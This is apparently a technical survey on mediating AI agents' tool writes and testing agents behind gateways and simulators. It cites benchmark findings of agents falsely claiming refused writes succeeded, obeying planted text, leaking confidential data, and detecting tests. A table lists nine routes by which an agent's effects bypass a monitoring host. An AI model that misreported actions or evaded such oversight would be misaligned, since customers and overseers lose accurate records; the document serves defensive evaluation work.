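Agentic Workflows, a product from the code-hosting service GitHub, separates an agent's proposals from the real writes. It opened for public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). Projects can use it to have an agent sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests) or update documentation in response to project events.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that can read a project but can only propose writes to it. An MCP server stores these proposals. After the agent exits, the system removes operations that the project's owner has not allowed, enforces limits such as three proposed code changes per run, and checks the content for secrets and unwanted links. A separate job, which has write permission but no direct contact with the agent, then carries out the remaining writes. Someone who tricks the agent with a malicious bug report therefore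 doesn't gain a key that can write to the project.

These are held writes rather than virtual ones, because the agent reads the project through a different server and won't see an issue it has proposed when it lists the issues. GitHub gives the proposed issue a temporary identifier so that the agent can refer to it before it exists, and substitutes the real number later.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the limits of this design. Each single write either succeeds or fails completely, but a batch is best-effort, so the job continues with the remaining writes after one fails. That is reasonable for five unrelated issues but would be dangerous for the shop, because the refund might fail and the email announcing it might still go out. Creating an issue is not idempotent, so doing it twice makes two issues. Separate runs also do not coordinate, so with a limit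 of three code changes per run, 20 simultaneous runs could propose 60.

The specification also allows some suspicious writes, with safeguards. If GitHub's threat detection is set to warn and flags a run, the system can still create an issue with a visible warning, but it won't close one. If the agent tried to add code directly to an existing proposal, the system instead opens a new proposal for a person to review.

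GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a way for owners to try a workflow before it writes anything. The agent runs normally, but the system skips each write and shows a preview of its full content. Owners can stage only the risky types of write and let the others through. Write operations that the owner has coded, such as a Slack notification, have to check for staged mode themselves, or the preview run will send a real message.

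GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends that a new workflow first only report, then run in staged mode, then go through a shadow evaluation if necessary, and only then write to the real project. In a shadow evaluation, the workflow makes real writes to a separate, disposable project. GitHub stresses that staged mode and shadow evaluation are not interchangeable, because staged mode tests the agent's judgement by letting the owner see what the agent would do, while shadow evaluation tests whether the writes work.

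For the shop, a preview could reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong payment. Other faults appear only when the writing job runs, such as the job lacking permission to issue refunds, or two runs answering the same complaint and both sending an apology. GitHub also advises recording the workflow's predictions as it makes them, so that people can later compare them with their own decisions.

### A refund released 90 minutes late

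Holding a write gives people time to check it, but the facts behind it can change in the meantime. Suppose that at 10:00 the support agent asks to refund the second of the customer's two payments, and the host holds the request. At 11:00 the customer phones, and a colleague who doesn't know about the held request refunds the first payment. At 11:30 a reviewer reads the agent's 10:00 request and approves it. The host releases the refund, so the customer gets both payments back and has paid nothing for the lamp.

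A version check would prevent this. Many systems give each record a version number that rises with every change. At 10:00 the host records that the order is at version 7. The colleague's refund raises it to version 8. At 11:30 the host finds that the versions differ, keeps the refund in the outbox and shows the reviewer what has changed. It should also hold the email telling the customer about the refund.

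The host has to check whether anything the decision relied on has changed, which here means checking the order and both payments. If it checked only the second payment, it would find no change, because the colleague refunded the first.

An idempotency key would not help in this case. The payment provider remembers each request's key, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the first result without moving money again. The colleague's refund had a different key or none, so the provider would treat the agent's refund as new. The key helps when the host sends the refund, loses the connection before the reply arrives and tries again. The host must create the key once, when the refund enters the outbox, and reuse it for every attempt. If the agent requests the same refund twice, the two outbox entries have different keys and the provider will accept both.

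| What happens | Version check on the second payment | Version check on the whole order | Idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague refunds the second payment at 11:00 | Stops the release | Stops the release | No help |
| The colleague refunds the first payment at 11:00 | No help | Stops the release | No help |
| The host sends the refund again after losing the reply | Unreliable | Unreliable | Prevents a second refund |
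| The colleague refunds the order between the host's check and its request | No help | No help | No help |

The version check is unreliable for a repeated request because the provider may still be processing the first one. The record then looks unchanged, and the host sends the refund again. If the first request has already gone through, the host finds a new version number but can't determine from it alone whether its own refund or somebody else's caused the change.

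The last row describes a gap of perhaps a second. Only the service can close it, by accepting a condition with the request, such as "refund this if the order is still at version 7", and checking the version at the moment it acts. If the service doesn't support this, the shop can lock the order in its own system while the host releases the refund, as long as colleagues also issue refunds through that system.

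The longer the host holds a write, the more likely the write is to become stale. If other people change an order at random, an average of λ times an hour, the chance of at least one change in *h* hours is 1 − *e*^(−λ*h*). At one change every ten hours, a refund held for 90 minutes has a 14% chance of being out of date, compared with 0.8% for one held for five minutes.

### The burden on reviewers

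Reviewers can't keep every wait down to five minutes. If the support agent makes 200 writes a day, the host holds 60 of them as external effects, and each takes two minutes to check, approvals take two hours a day. GitHub's specification lists manual approval as an inadequate remedy because it creates bottlenecks, and uses limits and automatic checks instead. This approach makes more sense for comments on a software project than for payments.

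Under Cordon's eighth invariant, no approval carries over to the next action, which makes approvals safer but more numerous. Cordon required 36 to 45 approvals across the 45 workflows, depending on the policy, about one per workflow. All of the workflows contained something harmful, so the figures don't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. Chen and colleagues list reusing approvals within a limited scope as future work.

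Reviewing a whole task at once can save time and catch more errors. If the refund, the email and the ticket change appear together, the reviewer can see that the email promises 45 dollars and the refund is for 40. The mismatch would be hard to spot if the three arrived as separate requests, perhaps to different people.

The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. For a refund, the host should let the request expire, because a late refund is easy to issue and a wrong one is hard to recover. For a routine email, it could send the message after ten minutes unless someone cancels it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. This kind of delay prevents harm only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so it suits mistakes that are easy to spot.

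### Steps that need a real reply

Some tasks need a write released before the end because the agent has to decide something based on the reply. If the provider might decline a refund, the agent needs to know before it chooses between a confirmation and an apology. If the agent's email only has to quote the refund's confirmation number, the host can insert a placeholder and fill in the real number later, as GitHub does for issues.

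The host then has to release that one write early, wait for the real reply and let the agent continue. This splits the task into parts. If validation fails in the second part, the host can still discard it, but the refund from the first has already happened.

The order of the steps can limit the damage. The agent should first finish everything reversible, such as checking the customer's purchase and drafting the reply. The host should then release the write with the uncertain outcome, and leave until last the steps it can safely repeat until they succeed, such as updating the ticket's status. A task with three early releases may also need three approvals, and if each takes 45 minutes, they add two and a quarter hours to the customer's wait.

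### Compensation, from sagas to GoEX

Once some of a task's writes have taken effect, the remaining remedy is compensation. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it for database transactions that run so long that they delay other users' transactions. They split the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and let other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions make up for the steps that completed.

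If a saga completes steps *T*₁ to *T*ⱼ and the next one fails, the compensations usually run in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ to *C*₁. Suppose the support agent charges 5 dollars for postage, reserves a replacement lamp and tries to book a courier, but the booking fails. The host cancels the reservation, then refunds the postage.

However, other people can see the intermediate steps. If the reserved lamp was the last one, another customer may have found it sold out and bought one elsewhere, and cancelling the reservation won't recover that sale. A compensation can also fail, for example when a refund goes to a closed card account. The host should therefore save what each compensation needs, such as the payment number, when it releases the write, and pass any failed compensation to a person.

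Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, an early system for agents based on the same idea. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will perform it, so GoEX executes the action first and lets the user undo it afterwards. They acknowledged that some work, such as an audit report, calls for checking the process instead.

GoEX has two ways to undo a change. With versioning, it keeps a database transaction open or saves the files in Git, and returns to the earlier state if the user objects. With reversal, it uses a language model to write an opposite action, such as deleting a Slack message the agent posted. Reversal lets other users keep working in the meantime, but the model may get the opposite action wrong. For database and file changes, GoEX can first try both the action and its reversal on a small copy. For web services, it records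 whether each reversal worked and uses that record next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Even one mistake may be unacceptable for a payment or a deletion, so developers can instead restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have prepared themselves.

For actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and provides only that service's key. A request about Slack therefore gives the agent no access to the user's bank, but the agent can still post the wrong message in Slack. Patil and colleagues described the design but did not measure how often the generated reversals work.

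A virtual write gives the reviewer much of what they wanted without the risk, because they can see the result before any money moves. Patil and colleagues made a similar proposal. Some services already offer a "dry run" that tests whether a request would succeed, and they suggested that services extend it to preview the resulting state.

### Replaying writes that already happened

Undoing everything is wasteful if only the last step failed. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPro, which repairs the failed part and keeps the earlier writes. The agent writes a short program containing all its calls, and ToolPro runs it on the service's side. If the program crashes, a language model repairs it and ToolPro reruns it from the beginning.

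Restarting a repaired program would normally repeat the writes it had already made, so ToolPro logs each completed write with its arguments and result. When the repaired program reaches a write, ToolPro looks for the earliest unused log entry for the same operation with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the logged result without contacting the service. Otherwise, it performs the write. ToolPro uses each entry only once per run, so a program that deliberately issues two identical 20-dollar refunds still issues both.

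Reads run again on every rerun, which can change what the program does. Suppose a program refunds the newest unrefunded payment. On the first run, it refunds the second of two payments and then crashes. On the next run, it reads the list again, and the first payment is now the newest unrefunded one. With simple matching, this refund would have no log entry, so the program would issue it too. ToolPro prevents this by stopping the replay if a repaired program changes the arguments or order of writes that have already happened. The agent then goes back to making one call at a time.

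The log doesn't prevent a duplicate write when the service's reply is lost. The service may have moved the money, but ToolPro has no completed write to replay, so it might send the refund again. If the service supports idempotency keys, ToolPro includes one so that the service can recognize the repeated request and not issue a second refund.

In 15 runs of three realistic workflows, switching off replay raised the average time from 17.9 to 21.5 seconds, and ToolPro had to go back to single calls in three runs, compared with none when replay was on. These figures do not measure duplicate writes. For those, Liu and colleagues rely on a short proof that covers only completed writes.

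### Database guarantees for agents

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four classic guarantees of a database transaction to agents. Atomicity means a task's effects become visible only if all the required steps succeed; otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them. Consistency means the outcome meets the task's conditions, even if the agent takes a different route each time. Isolation means agents working at the same time do not spoil each other's results. Durability means committed results and their evidence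 survive a crash. The paper names outdated observations as one threat to consistency. It proposes optimistic validation for conflicts between operations. The system lets work proceed without locks and checks for conflicts before committing, much like the version check on the lamp order.

One data-analysis agent works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, it discards the cycle's files, removes the failed attempt from its memory and tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% to 74.2%.

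A clean rollback may help an agent do better work as well as protect the real system. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, the agent scored 90.0%, compared with 78.3% when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in its files and memory. But the tasks consisted of analysing files, with no emails to send or payments to make, so the experiments did not test the compensation that the definition of atomicity includes.

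## How virtual replies change what the agent does

An agent chooses each step based on the text in its prompt, which contains the task, its earlier calls and the replies to them. If the host changes one reply, the agent may make a different next call and receive a different reply to it, so two runs that began identically can end very differently. A tester therefore needs to know how much the host's replies have changed the behaviour being tested.

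### One refund, five replies

Suppose the support agent has found the two charges for the lamp and calls the refund tool to send back 40 dollars. It still has to email the customer and close ticket 5121. The table shows what the agent might plausibly do after each reply, though models differ.

| Host's answer | What the agent reads | Likely next steps | What the run then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
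| Execute | A confirmation, then a payment list with the refund | Emails the customer and closes the ticket | Normal work, at a cost of 40 real dollars |
| Refuse | An error saying that nothing changed | Reports the failure, tries the shell, or tells the customer that the money is on its way | Honesty and restraint after a failure |
| Fake success | A confirmation, then a payment list without the refund | Refunds again or reports a fault, if it checks the list | Reaction to a contradiction |
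| Virtualise | A confirmation, then a payment list with the refund | Emails the customer and closes the ticket | Normal work, as far as the replies match the real ones |
| Hold | A notice that the refund awaits approval | Tells the customer that the refund is pending, or starts another ticket | Handling of delay |

The host's reply also determines how a tester should grade the email. "We have refunded your 40 dollars" is a false claim if the agent has just read that the refund failed. After a faked success the sentence is also false, but the agent had no reason to doubt the refund unless it checked the payment list. After a virtual write, the sentence agrees with everything the agent can read.

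### 2,337 runs behind a gateway

On 22 and 23 October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran their benchmark on Era by Eon, the product that simulates a company's business systems. The benchmark uses ten systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk, Jira and Slack, each with the programming interface of the real product. Ordinary code generates the company's records and computes the correct answer to each task from them.

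The 41 tasks are requests an employee might make. Each contains something that can lead an agent into misconduct, such as a confidential score beside the data a customer asked for, or a ticket comment where the customer falsely claims the company has approved a credit. Some tasks have a "safe twin" that looks the same but makes the requested action proper, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Code flags suspicious runs, and a person reads each one and decides whether it contains a violation.

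In most tasks, the gateway returns an error for a blocked write, reporting that the environment is read-only and nothing changed. In a few, it falsely reports that the write succeeded.

Nineteen models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,337 runs. Of these, 33 produced no usable answer. Of the other 2,304 runs, 918 (40%) contained a violation and 1,089 (47%) were correct. The remaining 297 contained no violation but did not accomplish the task.

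| Violation | Runs | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | 19 |
| Following planted text | 266 | 19 |
| Sensitive data sent to the wrong audience | 249 | 18 |
| Promise that no record supports | 93 | 19 |
| Action against a stated policy | 13 | 5 |
| Refusal of a safe twin | 7 | 4 |

False claims typically followed a refused write. In one task, the user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The gateway refused the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the update had gone through. Some false claims did not involve a refusal. In another task, nine models confirmed that a customer's file had arrived when no file had.

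Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22 to 24%, which are too close to rank. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%. Nova Pro avoided violations partly by accomplishing little. It was correct in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra.

Which model commits fewer violations depends on the kind of work. On refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On confidential fields and planted documents, GPT-6 Astra had 12 in 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had three. A shop choosing a support agent would learn more from the refund tasks than from the overall rate, although 18 runs is a small sample.

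A model can send a write and a message reporting it in the same turn, before it has received any reply. Sadon and colleagues don't count such a message as a false claim, because the model could not yet know that the write would fail. They set this rule and others after seeing a first version of the results. Together, these rules reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. Differences of a few points between models may therefore depend as much on the grading as on how the models behaved.

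### Refusal and faked success in the same benchmark

Sadon and colleagues included the faked replies to learn whether models behave differently when they get no sign that their writes are blocked. They had the gateway fake success in some tasks and refuse writes in others, but they do not compare the results of the two replies. With this design, any difference in violations might come from the tasks rather than the replies.

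A fair comparison would run every task under both replies, with the same model and the same data. If the runs were independent, about 350 runs under each reply would detect a fall in the violation rate from 40% to 30% four times out of five. Repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other, so a tester would need more than that. Adding virtual writes as a third condition would show how much of the misconduct depends on the write failing.

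Virtual writes would probably change how often agents make false claims. If the gateway had virtualised the allergy correction, the agent would have told the clinic something that agreed with the record it could read. The 290 runs are therefore mainly evidence of what models do after a write fails, which also happens in production when an account lacks permission or a service is down. They don't estimate how often these models would mislead customers in a company where writes succeed.

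### What a blocked write can and cannot show

The gateway keeps the full content of each blocked write, which shows what the agent attempted. Sadon and colleagues grade the write as if it had succeeded. If an agent quotes a confidential score in a message to a customer, the run counts as a disclosure even though the customer never receives the message. In one task, twelve models included the score in at least one run, and seven did so in all three. This is strong evidence about those models because they wrote the message before any virtual reply to it could influence them.

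Blocking also keeps the company's data fixed, so every run starts from the same records and the precomputed answers stay correct. With virtual writes, the grading code would have to allow for each agent's changes.

If the host blocks a write, the tester sees what the agent tried to do but not how it would have handled the consequences. Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong payment. If the refund appears in the payment list, the agent may notice the mistake and tell a colleague, or it may refund the other payment too.

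The agent's later attempts are also weaker evidence than its first. In one benchmark task, the agent has to escalate a ticket by raising its priority, adding a note and posting in Slack, and the gateway refuses all three. If an agent stops after the first refusal, the tester never sees what it would have posted. Another agent may try a workaround it would not have needed if the write had succeeded. A tester should therefore count attempts before the first refusal separately from those after it.

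### Forty replies at 98%

Virtual writes let a run continue, but the run stays realistic only if the host's replies lead the agent to the same actions as real replies would. Let *p* be the probability that a virtual reply leads to the same next step as the real one. If the replies are independent, the share of runs that still match the real run after *n* replies is *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 40, this is about 45%.

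| Replies that lead to the real next step | Runs still on the real path after 10 replies | After 40 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

For 95% of 40-reply runs to stay on the real path, at most about one in 780 of the host's replies could change the agent's next step.

An agent can take different steps with virtual replies than it would with real ones and still reach the same result. For example, it may read the ticket before the payments, rather than after, and still refund the right charge. Models also vary between runs when every reply is identical, so the tester should first measure that variation, for example by repeating the task in a vendor's test account, and attribute only the additional variation to the host.

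In practice, errors are not independent, because one fault in a simulator can affect many replies. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four such faults that its researchers found in their own sandbox:

- A query in unfamiliar syntax returned an empty list instead of an error, so the agent learned that nobody matched.
- The sandbox ignored misspelled field names, so the agent received the whole database when it had asked for a filtered list.
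- Every investment portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't detect its own mistakes.
- A widened search returned the fifty records that best complied with the rules, so the agent could not reach the forbidden ones whatever it tried.

The last fault hid the misconduct that the researchers wanted to measure. It caused no test failures, and they found it only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and the researchers discarded another 45.

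As with misclassified writes, the number of runs affected depends on how the errors cluster. At an error rate of 2%, 80 of the 4,000 replies in 100 runs of 40 replies each change the agent's next step, and these could divert anywhere from two to 80 runs from the real path. A fault in the refund tool would be close to the worst case for the shop, because nearly every run uses that tool once.

One error can also cause others. If the payment list omits a virtual refund and the agent issues a second one, every later reply about that customer has to account for both refunds, although the real shop would have had only one.

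An OpenAI study shows how much a mismatch can distort a measured rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from earlier models, had a new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction.

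Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the responses rather than the simulated tools, so the result is a warning about mismatches in general. They note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a host that returns too few tool failures could make an agent look safer than it is.

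### Snowglobe at a bank

Snowglobe, made by Guardrails AI, simulates both the customers who write to a support agent and the tools the agent calls. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used it at the bank Nubank to test agents that help customers with their cards. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI.

Snowglobe uses a description of the agent and the definitions of its tools to build a profile of how the tools relate to each other and what form their data takes. It then creates records for each simulated customer and a plan for how those records should change during the conversation. When the agent calls a tool that could read or change customer data, the language model playing the customer writes the reply, using the records and the profile. The conversations don't share a database, so they can't affect each other.

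The agent still chooses its own tools and their order. But the same model generates both the customer's story and the bank's records, so they may agree more often than they would in reality, where a customer may be wrong about which card she ordered.

Alcobaça and colleagues compared Snowglobe with production using four versions of the agent that Nubank had deployed. For each version, they used 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. A language model judged every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. The table gives the average failure rate.

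| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the other two. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. Kendall's tau, a rank measure, was 0.67, which means five of the six pairs of versions were in the right order. A simpler simulator that prompted language models directly scored −0.09 and −0.33 on these measures.

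Four versions are too few to establish how well the scores agree. A random ordering of them would match production at least as well as Snowglobe's 17% of the time (4 of 24 possible orderings). From version 1 to version 2, failures rose by 22.5 percentage points in simulation but only 2.9 in production, so a team relying on the simulated scores would have greatly overestimated how much worse version 2 was.

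The simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real ones. Experts correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. They saw the dialogue but not the tool calls, so their judgements are weak evidence of whether the tool replies were realistic.

Alcobaça and colleagues claim that an imperfect simulation can still help a team choose which changes to try on customers, and their live results support this. They screened 29 configurations in simulation with Snowglobe, then improved the chosen one's prompt. In live use, the new model raised the share of sessions completed without a request for human help by 8.8 percentage points. They did not test a comparison group of candidates chosen without Snowglobe, so its own contribution is uncertain. They also say that the method does not test side effects or lasting changes of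 state, which a host with virtual writes has to reproduce.

### Recognising tests and simulated tools

The agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Models are good at recognising conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

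*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real sessions, using a more varied set of 746 transcripts. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5.

Part of this ability may be sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which detectors trained to separate benchmark questions from chats mostly picked up the prompt's layout. A genuine signal remained in a better-matched design. Li and colleagues also found that 11% of the variation in their scores for real sessions depended on which model wrote the transcript.

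None of these results isolates the effect of simulated tools. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) came closer by separating the task from the environment. The study repeated ordinary coding tasks from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code, with a language model writing the tool replies. Shown a real and a simulated session side by side, most models identified the simulated one less often than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could tell a scenario with an opportunity to sabotage safety research from real use, even though it used the same simulated tools. They recognized it more from the task than from the tools, often because the stakes were unusually high.

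Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judge model had to pick the real ending to a session over a simulated one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost an even split, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Although the researchers also strengthened the judge, they had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds, so another judge might do better.

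Small inconsistencies can reveal a simulation to an agent. In early experiments for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents running a simulated habitat noticed sensor clocks that counted from zero, placeholder names and two successive readings with the same timestamp. After the researchers corrected these, no agent wrote in its reports on 672 episodes that it was in a simulation. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the agents thought the habitat was real.

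*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists other cues from earlier research, including testing vocabulary and a tool for submitting an answer. Agents in the Era benchmark had such a tool, and most refusals included a statement that the environment was read-only. Sadon and colleagues did not measure whether the models suspected a test.

### Does suspicion change conduct?

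The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports two studies. In one, Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned a test behaved more safely, and that for one model, Kimi K2.5, the suspicion itself caused more refusals. In the other, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on benchmark behaviour, both when they inserted statements of suspicion into the reasoning of several open models and when they compared the models' own runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

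*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark of models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of single-turn episodes, but in only 6% of episodes where they acted step by step and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain this difference, since more obviously dangerous tasks may both arouse suspicion and discourage unsafe actions. Suspicion also did not always lead to safe behavior. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, and then carried out the dangerous instruction.

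If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a separate reasoning step mention tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. A tester can get better evidence by keeping the task fixed and changing one cue, such as the timestamps or the wording of a refusal. If the agent's behavior changes, the cue has affected the result, whether or not the agent mentions a test.

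A model can also mistake reality for a simulation. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites AISI's July incident, in which agents attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that the internet they were using was real.

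## What the host misses or alters compared with a directly invoked agent

A shop that tests its support agent behind a tool host usually wants to know how the agent will behave when staff start it directly, with its own tools and keys. The test can mislead the shop in two ways. Some of the agent's actions may bypass the host and be missing from its record. This is a gap in coverage, which is the share of an agent's possible effects that pass through the host. The agent may also act differently because the host has changed its tools, replies or timing, which is a gap in equivalence.

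Suppose the shop counts the runs in which the agent refunds the wrong payment. Let *D* be the rate for the directly invoked agent, *M* the true rate for the mediated agent, and *H* the rate that the host's record shows. Then

*D* − *H* = (*D* − *M*) + (*M* − *H*).

The first bracket is the equivalence gap and the second is the coverage gap. The host alone supplies only *H*. The gaps can also cancel out. If the agent makes more mistakes behind the host than it would directly, but makes some of them through scripts that the host misses, *H* may equal *D* by accident, and the two may differ on the next set of tasks.

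### Nine routes around the host

| Route | Why the host may miss it | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in shell | The harness runs the command itself | A wrapper in the harness, or the operating system |
| Built-in editor | The harness changes files directly | An overlay beneath the whole harness |
| Built-in browser | One click can send many web requests | A network proxy, if the browser trusts its certificate |
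| Child processes | The host receives the first command but not what the program does next | The operating system |
| Start-up scripts and hooks | They run without a tool call | A sandbox around the whole harness |
| Tools on the model provider's servers | The provider makes the call and returns the result to the model | No layer at the shop, so the operator has to switch them off |
| Credentials found on disk | They work on any route that the host does not control | Removing them, and keeping the working keys on the host |
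| Other agents that the agent starts | Each has its own loop and tools | The operating system if they run on the same machine, and nothing at the shop once they run elsewhere |
| Processes that outlive the run | The host has stopped recording | Destroying the machine after the run |

Child processes are the main reason to put a layer in the operating system, because a wrapper in the harness can't monitor a program that a tool has started. A network proxy alone can miss their traffic too. Operators often direct an agent's traffic to a proxy through an environment setting, but Firma's *The sandbox boundary* points out that a child process may not inherit the setting. The operating system then has to force the traffic through the proxy.

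Many products sandbox only command-line tools. Hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain events), scripts in skills, and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. This advice comes from the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, and includes no figures on how often agents run code outside the sandbox in these ways.

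Docker runs an agent's sandbox in a virtual machine but, by design, starts local MCP servers outside it, on the user's machine. It enforces its MCP rules through a gateway separate from the web proxy. If the shop's payment tool were a local MCP server, its request to the payment provider would probably not appear in the sandbox's network record, so the shop would also need the gateway's record.

No wrapper, proxy or kernel monitor at the shop can intercept tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search and code execution, or replace their results before the model reads them. The operator can close this gap in coverage by leaving these tools out of the request to the provider, but the agent then differs more from a directly invoked one, which would have had them.

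Processes can outlive the run that started them. Zed's *Commit log* records that when a user of the Zed code editor started a new session while Claude Code was still responding, the old session's process kept running. Zed's developers changed the editor to end every process that such an agent had started. Destroying the whole machine is more thorough, but it would not cancel a job that the agent had scheduled on an outside service, so the host has to catch that write when the agent makes it.

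Some changes an agent makes to project files take effect only later, when the developer uses other tools that run those files as code outside any sandbox. An overlay prevents this until the changes are released, and the reviewer should then read changes to build scripts with particular care.

### Zed, Grida and agentvfs

Since release 1.14, Zed has by default sandboxed two of its own agent's tools, the terminal and a tool that fetches web pages. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, terminal commands can read most files but write only inside the project and a temporary location. They can't change Git's own records, and they have no network access unless the user approves it. The file-editing tool runs outside this sandbox, as do language servers, which analyse code as the developer types. Zed says the sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers either.

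The terminal sandbox doesn't cover external agents either. These are separate programs, such as Codex or Claude Agent, that connect to the editor through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). A developer could therefore use the same Claude model in two threads of the same editor, with a sandboxed terminal in only one. Zed's *External Agents* explains that such an agent usually has its own login, tools and settings. Zed may pass its list of MCP servers to the agent, which may also read a list of its own. If the shop added a tool host only to Zed's list, the host would receive only some of the agent's MCP calls.

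Zed's sandbox can also fail open. If the Linux program that creates it is unavailable, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and add a warning to the tool's output. That may be acceptable when a developer is watching, but in an unattended test the command has already run by the time anyone reads the warning.

Grida, an open-source design tool, has a stricter rule. Its *Execution authority* treats any external agent that runs its own loop as raw execution, meaning software whose effects Grida has not bounded in advance, even if Grida supplies the agent. It requires Grida to confine the agent's entire process tree and to fix the permitted files, network destinations and credentials before the agent starts. If Grida can't enforce those limits on a platform, it must withhold the agent. The same applies to network connections, where "an incompatible opaque client remains unavailable". The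 user can explicitly choose full access, but Grida must label this unconfined and may never fall back to it because a confined launch has failed.

Grida's *Desktop agent authority* says that the required sandbox is not yet enabled on Windows, so under the rule Windows users get neither the shell nor external agents. Grida's own file tools remain available there, which its documentation acknowledges as a breach of the rule. A sandbox also confines an agent without mediating it, so it can block a refund but can't return a virtual one.

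agentvfs, an open-source virtual filesystem for agents, mediates one command at a time. The agent requests a command, and agentvfs checks it against a policy, saves a checkpoint if the operator has configured one, and presents the virtual workspace as an ordinary folder. It then runs the command and returns the output, any error text, the exit code and a list of changed files, as its documentation explains. agentvfs' *Architecture Overview* adds that it does not try to observe every process that a script starts.

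That limit affects files and outside services differently. Suppose the agent runs `python3 fix.py`, and the script edits a draft reply and refunds the lamp. The edit lands in the virtual workspace and appears in the list of changed files, even though agentvfs never examined the code that made it. The refund is a web request, which nothing in this design would catch. Because a host can catch an effect without intercepting every call that led to it, testers should measure coverage by which effects the host catches, not by how many calls it logs.

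### Tools, terminals and prompts in changed form

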